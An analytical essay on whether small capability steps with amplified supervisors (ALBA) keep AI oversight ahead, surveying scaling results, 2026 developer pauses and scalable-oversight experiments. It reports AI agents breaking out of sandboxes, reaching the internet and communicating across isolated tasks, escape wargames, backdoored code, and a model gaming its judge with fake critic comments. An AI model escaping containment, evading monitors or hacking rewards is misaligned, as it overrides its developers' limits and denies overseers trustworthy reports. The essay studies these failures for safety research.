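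Current models can be far more capable at some tasks than at others. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but initially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. A supervisor that judged the model by its score on these games would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

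At every step, a developer using ALBA would have to measure each skill that a learner could use against its supervisor, such as hiding a flaw in a program. This is harder than plotting one overall score.

### Algorithms that look weak when they are small

A new algorithm that is only a little better than the old one on a small model may have a much bigger advantage at full size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

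Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that even an early version of the transformer would have a 352-fold advantage at that scale. A developer that measured an eightfold advantage on small models and assumed it would stay the same would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 40. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better ways to adjust the parameters during training, gave about the same benefit at every size.

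A developer can still build weaker versions of a system by giving the new algorithm fewer resources. A small transformer, for example, is weaker than a large one. But ability may rise more steeply with resources than it did under the old algorithm, so an increase in resources that was safe before could now be too large. A developer that relied on past experience to choose these increases would discover the problem only by measuring the new models.

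A developer might also never build the weaker copies. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of an algorithm that does worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones. *GATE* points out that LSTMs can still beat transformers on some tasks. If small versions of a new algorithm were useless, most companies would abandon it, and a company that persisted might go straight to a large model. This would fit Byrnes's prediction that a brain-like algorithm will attract little attention until late, although he expects it to need very little compute.

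The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap. Settings matter a lot in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the performance of larger models from ones with as few as 4 million parameters. They saw no reliable trend when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. In the smallest models, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% in a model over 30 times as large.

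A careless developer could therefore train a small copy that is much weaker than the algorithm can produce at that size. The next larger model would then seem to improve sharply, although part of the improvement would come from better settings. Searching through hundreds of combinations of settings is feasible for the smallest models in this study, which train in under an hour on one chip. Capability changes more smoothly with resources than it appears to when copies are poorly tuned, so a developer that wants to rely on limiting resources has to tune each copy properly.

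### Ability added after training

A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, so that it could build on earlier work.

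Those headline scores come from different amounts of thinking, but when the amount is the same the gap is still at least 35 points. The results also test thinking time as a throttle:

| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

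In the Standard harness, more thinking generally helped, but the model did twice as well with no thinking as with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, thinking time made hardly any difference, though scores may have been too close to the 100% maximum to show one. Still, a developer that tried to hold Astra back on these games by limiting its thinking would have failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases, so cutting thinking time from a high level may lower scores very little at first.

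OpenAI had seen a smaller version of this effect two months earlier. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining. The test setup had therefore caused part of the weakness that made the model look so uneven.

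A change to the surrounding software could therefore move a carefully weakened copy far past its supervisor. Developers should at least test each copy in the best harness they have, though this may not be enough because models can build their own tools. In a separate ARC Prize test that let Astra run code, Astra wrote different software for each game, including a route-finder for a maze and a program to predict where guards would move. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most academic studies of scaling keep the surrounding software fixed, and that larger jumps might appear if it improved at the same time.

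Extra help can also do more for a stronger model. Shah and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step begins to improve its answers only above a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues let models attempt programming problems repeatedly and found that extra attempts raised the chance of at least one success faster in models with more training. This is mildly encouraging for ALBA, which needs amplification to keep working as the algorithm's resources increase. But programming problems come with tests that show which attempts are correct, whereas a supervisor that makes a hundred attempts at a judgement still has to work out which one is right.

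### A test of the throttle

A direct experiment would keep the algorithm and the supervisor fixed, and measure how well the supervisor oversees the models as their training compute increases. Researchers could train models over a hundredfold range of compute in steps of 20%, with ten copies at each step, and give each model careful tuning and the best available harness. They would ask each model to hide flaws in programs and research reports, and record how many the supervisor found. Before each step, they would predict the result from the models they had already trained.

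If the copies cost the same as the runs in the ALBA example, training them all would cost nearly 60 times as much as training one copy of the largest model. That would be too expensive for the biggest models but not for ones of moderate size. Each study so far covers part of this design. Krajewski and colleagues trained at 48 levels of compute, and Zhao and colleagues used hundreds of seeds, but both scored models on test questions instead of comparing them with a supervisor.

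The most useful result would be a sudden fall in the share of flaws that the supervisor finds. If it found 90% at one step and 40% at the next, the researchers could train more models between the two. If halving the step roughly halves the fall, capability changes smoothly with resources and the original step was too big. If individual copies still drop from 90% to 40% however close together the steps are, no step is small enough, and the developer would need a different way to keep the supervisor ahead. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a very different algorithm, because a developer facing a fast takeoff may be using one that nobody has scaled before.

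## Would developers stop at each intermediate system?

ALBA needs 26 rounds to raise capability a hundredfold in steps of 20%, which would take a year at two weeks of testing per round and more than four years at two months per round. The rounds can't run side by side, because each one produces the supervisor for the next. A developer taking small steps therefore has to be willing to accept the delay while its rivals keep building.

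How much this matters depends on how fast the rivals are moving. Suppose a developer wants to keep up with an industry in which effective compute doubles every D months, and each of its rounds takes T months. Every round then has to cover the progress the industry makes in the meantime, so the size of a step is

2^(T/D) − 1

| Doubling time | Step with two-week rounds | Step with two-month rounds |
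|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3% | 12% |
| 4 months | 8% | 41% |
| 1 month | 38% | 300% |

To keep its steps at 20% without falling behind, the developer has to finish each round in about a quarter of a doubling time. That is 32 days if the doubling time is four months and eight days if it is one month.

### What a round contains

Of the training, evaluation and correction in each round, AI can speed up some parts much more than others.

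Training a system and running the experiments needed to correct it take computing time that extra thinking can't remove. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a simple model of this limit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), in which progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If researchers work ten times faster with the same computing power, they make discoveries only about three times faster, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

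The same kind of limit applies to a round. Suppose a two-month round includes 20 days of computing that AI can't shorten. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the round takes 24 days and all 26 rounds take about 20 months. Even if everything else took no time, the 26 rounds would take 17 months. The early rounds could go faster, since their training runs are much smaller.

Evaluation may be the hardest part to hand to AI. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed at 79% of the tasks its researchers give them in monitoring training runs. Their success rate is only 29% at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according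 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI systems acting as researchers did very well at fixing known faults, but the tests already existed. For now, AI seems likely to speed up fixing faults more than deciding what to test for.

Outside review is slower still. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) published its review of the report in May. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as its own tests. A developer that built a new system every two weeks would have built about six more while waiting for the review.

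METR's next review lasted 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic finished training at least one new internal model during the review, and probably two, based on the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How large real steps are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If OpenAI had stopped to test a new system every two weeks over that period, each would have scored only about 0.6 points more than the last. The gaps between tested systems would become a problem if progress became several times faster while testing didn't.

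The steps between released models are larger and harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That is nearly five steps of 20% in a single release. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the figure for Opus 4.5 is exact, Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from a third of a step to fourteen steps ahead.

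Cotra attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

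Before that update, METR's time horizons had been doubling about every four months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If horizons were a good measure of capability, a developer would have to build and test a system about once a month to keep each increase in capability to 20%.

Time horizons are a poor way to measure equal steps in capability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that always lengthened the horizon by the same proportion would sometimes take a much bigger step than it intended.

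Horizons on test tasks may also exaggerate what models can do in a real laboratory. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task agents reliably complete in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are big gains in seven months, but an agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is a long way from working alone for days. The figures also depend on which tasks OpenAI's staff give the agents, and those may have changed as the agents improved.

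### AI that speeds up its own development

Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though the company used its own models for the ratings. Leading more of the work doesn't necessarily make progress faster. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models were doubling the pace of progress yet.

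METR reached a different view in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's overall estimate is that progress has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but wasn't confident about that.

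Cotra estimates how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. In her model, this requires four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster, she guesses that the true figure is now about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are close, but that may not mean much, because METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a similar survey and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

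Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of its reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. The estimate also covers "well specified tasks", which are the kind AI does best. Other measures show less acceleration. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index puts frontier progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024, and far short of double. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests this is because the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the chart includes models the company hasn't released.

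If METR is right, the time available for each round is already shrinking. Halving a four-month doubling time to two months would reduce the longest round that keeps steps at 20% from 32 days to 16. A warning threshold could also come too late to help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reaching the threshold for a doubled pace would not commit Anthropic to stopping. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

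### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some uses of its frontier models in its research systems. It then halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" when describing the security work.

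One part of this pause came close to what ALBA requires. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, to look for problems in the models' behaviour and gather evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. So a leading developer was willing to study weaker systems before building a stronger one, though only after an attack on another company prompted it to.

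The second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

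In between, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, reached the live internet and discovered ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new defences, which include training environments cut off from the internet. This is a good example of AI shortening the correction part of a round. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

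OpenAI also withheld one version of a model, but it released the next about two months later. In late September the press reported that the company had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its authorised scope. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. One reviewer, Mowshowitz, considers the new model "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and complains that it chases high marks from AI graders instead of doing what the user wanted.

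Anthropic disclosed in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies' pauses are evidence of restraint, since they were expensive and voluntary. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only 14 and 11 days, each about as long as one short round. The companies used the pauses mostly to strengthen the surroundings in which models train. Every pause also followed an incident or a failed test, whereas a chain of small steps requires developers to stop 26 times when nothing has gone wrong.

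### Pledges and rivals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Trump said the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

Amodei made his appeal while METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much faster the company had become. A company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to do so alone, so the contrast isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but since February 2026 its policy has been to do so only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

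A developer's lead limits how many extra rounds it can complete before its rivals catch up. If it is a month ahead and each round takes two weeks that its rivals don't spend, it can complete two of the 26. To complete them all, it would need a year's lead or an agreement that slowed its rivals as well.

An agreement would require each company to see how fast the others were moving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, and proposed that all developers do the same so that the pace can be tracked. Commercial secrecy limits fuller disclosure. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could help others go faster. They might, but redacting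 them also makes it harder for rivals to trust one another's restraint.

### The oversight gap

Counting pauses and rounds doesn't tell anyone whether supervision is keeping up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the oversight gap, which is the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount it actually gets:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

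They use "oversight" to mean both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes skilled staff and monitoring tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and still not use it, because checking costs money or delays a launch.

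AI can widen or narrow the gap. It gives people more to check and may erode the expertise they need to check it, while faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. But AI agents leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly in a way human employees wouldn't tolerate, and can take over routine work so that researchers have more time for checking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that researchers might spend that time making AI more capable instead.

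Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can actually subtract one from the other. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest indicators of change. Companies could record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, what AI systems have permission to do and how often those systems subvert controls. The most laborious indicator would require rechecking reviewed work to count the errors that the original reviewers missed.

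At OpenAI, agent activity appears to have grown faster than the staff time spent on safety. Its agents' daily activity per researcher rose elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, iXBT reports. Between January and September, the staff time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77%. These figures don't cover the same work, and automated monitoring may have made up much of the difference. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so oversight has fallen short at least some of the time.

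A developer could use this measure to decide when to take the next step, by waiting until the gap had stopped growing instead of testing for a fixed two weeks. Some systems would then need longer than others, and competition makes it difficult to spend the extra time.

### Building early to avoid a sudden climb

Some people at OpenAI have long argued that a gradual takeoff depends on moving quickly now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this view, though its two writers don't fully accept it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people can.) The central worry is an overhang, a stock of computing power or money that developers could suddenly put into AI. If the industry waits while chips keep improving, the first developer to start again can make a huge jump. If the industry instead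 builds the strongest systems it can at each stage, little computing power or money is left unused, and capability rises more evenly.

Supporters of building early also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. One commenter guesses that a six-month pause now would mean about three fewer months during takeoff. By that estimate, building early is better if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another commenter guesses that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much as a month before it. Coordination may also be easier while only a few companies, most of them in the West, can build leading models.

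The overhang from pauses like OpenAI's would be small. At a doubling time of four months, 11 days of progress is about 6%, so even a developer that caught up all at once would take a step much smaller than 20%. A moratorium of several years on large training runs would create a much larger overhang.

The main objection is that a company can't choose a slow takeoff. It can build powerful AI sooner, but how fast AI improves afterwards depends mostly on the technology. If progress would be sudden anyway, building early leaves less time to prepare. Anthropic's recent acceleration strengthens this objection. METR found that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and thinks most of it comes from AI doing research. Using up spare hardware early does little to prevent such a speed-up, and may help to start it, because the early models accelerate the company's research.

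## How oversight fares in games where the capability gap is measured

Oversight of AI research has no standard measure, so it is hard to tell whether supervision is keeping up. Oversight is easier to measure in games where one AI model plays the supervisor and another tries to get past it, because researchers can rate both players and see how often the weaker one wins. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this with four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, then used the ratings to calculate whether a chain of supervisors would do better than a single supervisor facing a much stronger model.

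### Rating both sides

Engels and colleagues call the supervisor the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. Models play both roles against one another, and their win rates determine their Elo ratings, much as in chess. Each model gets two ratings for each game, since it may be better at hiding a flaw than at finding one. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

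Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two chatbots' answers they prefer. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, partly because people may prefer an answer for reasons other than the intelligence behind it.

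Some researchers expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, getting slightly cleverer doesn't help, as with a toddler playing chess. Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Eventually it levels off because a player can't improve on perfect play, as in noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle stage is the gain in skill for each point of general ability, so with a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points of skill at that game.

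To test this, Engels and colleagues used a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy, though a few of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern well.

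### Four games

The main experiments used up to 14 models from early 2025 or earlier. The weakest was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with an Arena rating of 1103, and the strongest was OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, with 1377.

In Mafia, five villagers, who act as the Guards, try to identify one secret Mafia member. The Mafia member eliminates a player each night, and everyone discusses and votes by day. Stronger models played both roles better, but general ability helped the villagers more, so the ability to detect deception improved faster than the ability to deceive.

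In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks a winner. The judge is the Guard and wins by choosing the correct answer. The questions came from four existing collections, including one about common misconceptions. On three of the four, stronger models were better judges, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with model strength. On the fourth, ratings were mostly flat for both roles.

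In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives the wrong output for an input the Houdini has chosen. The Guard then checks whether the altered program contains a hidden flaw. General ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis were better at producing flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weaker models. The trend might therefore flatten once every model can write working flaws.

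Wargames is a role-playing exercise set at a fictional AI company. One model, the Houdini, plays an AI that tries to win people's trust and escape, and another, the Guard, plays its monitor. Each submits five actions for every simulated month. A third model, the Narrator, decides what happens and, after five months, whether the AI escaped. Stronger models were better at monitoring but barely better at escaping. The Narrator may be as responsible for this result as the players are. In 12% of the transcripts, it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI tries to manipulate.

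Engels and colleagues then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the target were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, assuming the best number of intermediate supervisors for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps both, the villagers more | 13.5% |
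| Backdoor Code | Helps both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the monitor, hardly the escaper | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the target is even stronger. Debate does better for two reasons. First, the debaters work against each other, so when both become more persuasive, much of the improvement cancels out. This is a real advantage of the method, as long as the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge. Second, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time is therefore barely better than chance.

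Wargames has the lowest oversight success rate, even though general ability helps the monitor more than the escaper. The flat line for escapers shows only that strong models were about as hard to contain as weak ones, and a weak monitor can lose to both.

### Why more steps aren't always better

Engels and colleagues call a chain of AI supervisors "nested scalable oversight". They treat each step as a separate game, and the Guard has to win every one. They therefore multiply the chances of winning each game to get the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Adding a step makes each game easier for the Guard but adds another game it could lose.

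When general ability is worth the same to both sides, point for point, their formula comes to

P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps, and a is the Guard's advantage, which is how many points higher the Guard would be rated than the Houdini if both had the same general ability. The table gives the results for a 400-point gap. The last row uses ALBA's 26 rounds.

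| Steps | No advantage | 300-point advantage | 1,000-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 97% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 98% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 26 | about 0% | 1% | 91% |

If the Guard has a 300-point advantage and oversight crosses a 400-point capability gap in one step, the Guard is effectively 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, it is 100 points ahead in each game, and it wins each one 64% of the time and both 41% of the time. With four steps, it wins each game 76% of the time but all four only 33% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage, every extra step lowers its chance of winning all the games.

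Very small steps do badly because the Guard can still lose when the gap is tiny. As the steps shrink, the two players in each game approach equal general ability. At equal ability, a Guard with a 300-point advantage wins 85% of the time, and it would have to win 26 such games in a row. With equal slopes, splitting a 400-point gap into more than two steps never helps, however large the Guard's advantage.

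This weakens the case for ALBA's small steps. But ALBA also amplifies the supervisor before every round, and in the formula amplification would count as part of the advantage. If a thousand copies with plenty of time were worth 1,000 points, even 26 steps would succeed 91% of the time. So a developer would gain much more from amplifying the supervisor better than from taking smaller steps. The four games provide little evidence of how large that gain could be. The closest is Backdoor Code, where the Guard judges each program five times and uses the majority verdict.

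The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that every new model tries to get past its supervisor. If only one model in ten did so, and each model's intentions were independent of the last one's, the chance of avoiding a failure with two steps and a 300-point advantage would rise from 41% to about 93%. But their intentions may well not be independent when each system helps to train its successor.

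The best number of steps also depends on the game. When general ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini, as in Mafia, more steps become worthwhile as the gap widens, because later Guards gain more from added ability than their opponents do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a moderate gap and one for a large gap, because the stronger models are then better at writing flaws than at finding them.

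Even if each chain is likely to succeed, developers who have to repeat the process may eventually lose control. Suppose each chain has a 5% chance of a failure that permanently ends their control. After 13 or 14 chains, the chance that they are still in control falls to about half. That takes more than three years at one chain every three months, but only about six months at one every two weeks. A fast takeoff could therefore bring the same cumulative risk much sooner, even if the capability gap at each step were no wider.

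### How close the games come to supervision

The percentages for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. All of these models are now far behind the leading systems. Engels and colleagues assumed that the straight lines would continue and that skill would not level off in any game.

The Houdinis also misbehaved because they were prompted to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might plan more carefully or wait for a better chance. The Houdinis were not trained against their Guards, whereas a learner in ALBA would be. Both differences could make supervision look easier in the games than it is.

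Other simplifications in these games may make oversight look harder than it is. A real supervisor can run extra tests, read records of what a model did and ask for a second opinion. A supervisor who misses one flaw also doesn't always lose control permanently. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, so a team of engineers working with the Guard would have caught some that it missed. But in a large real program, an attacker could spread a flaw across many files.

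I would therefore put little weight on the exact success rates. The differences between games are more informative. The same increase in general ability helped the supervisor in one game and its opponent in another, so a developer can't tell how safe an increase is from its size alone.

### Debates with weaker judges

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of supervision in 2018. In theory, if the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the problem, debate lets a weak judge settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes many that would take far too long to check directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this theory covers which answers a judge could certify, but not whether training would produce a model that computes the right ones.

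Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, such as a passage they could quote from, and debate helped in those cases. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested weak judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and the gains were small or absent. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in this and similar experiments did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That requirement makes consultancy a fairly weak baseline for judging debate.

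*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a setup in which a consultant argued for the answer it had come up with. In the debate version, a critic also looked at the answer and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

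Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The judges improved by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, though one of these gains shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

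The size of the capability gap didn't explain which pairings benefited. Two pairings had almost identical gaps, but only one benefited. In that one, both models came from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the stronger model solved 74% of the programming problems on its own while its judge solved 65%. In the other, both models were versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they solved 68% and 59%. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked what the critic said.

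The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking answers for itself when a critic was present. Among its correct verdicts, it had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was right. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a judge.

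They also suggest a problem for a chain with very small steps. If the new model is hardly better than its supervisor at spotting mistakes, its critiques give the supervisor little new information. A wider gap makes the critic more useful, but also more dangerous if it is dishonest.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about unfamiliar technologies, with other models as judges. When the judges started from their own views, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model far less capable than the debaters, fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing.

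### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

These experiments collected judges' verdicts but didn't train anything on them. Training is a harder test because the model being trained can learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's judgements provide the rewards for training another. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had no access to the correct answers and didn't change during training.

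At the start, the learner was slightly worse at the problems than its judge. When its rewards depended only on the judge, it improved for a while and then began to get worse, even though its rewards kept rising. It had learned to write comments in its solutions that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

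At its best, this learner solved 72.6% of the test problems, compared with 66.7% for the judge. It was never more than about six points ahead, yet it still learned to mislead the judge. This is direct evidence that a supervisor can be unsafe even when the learner is only slightly ahead.

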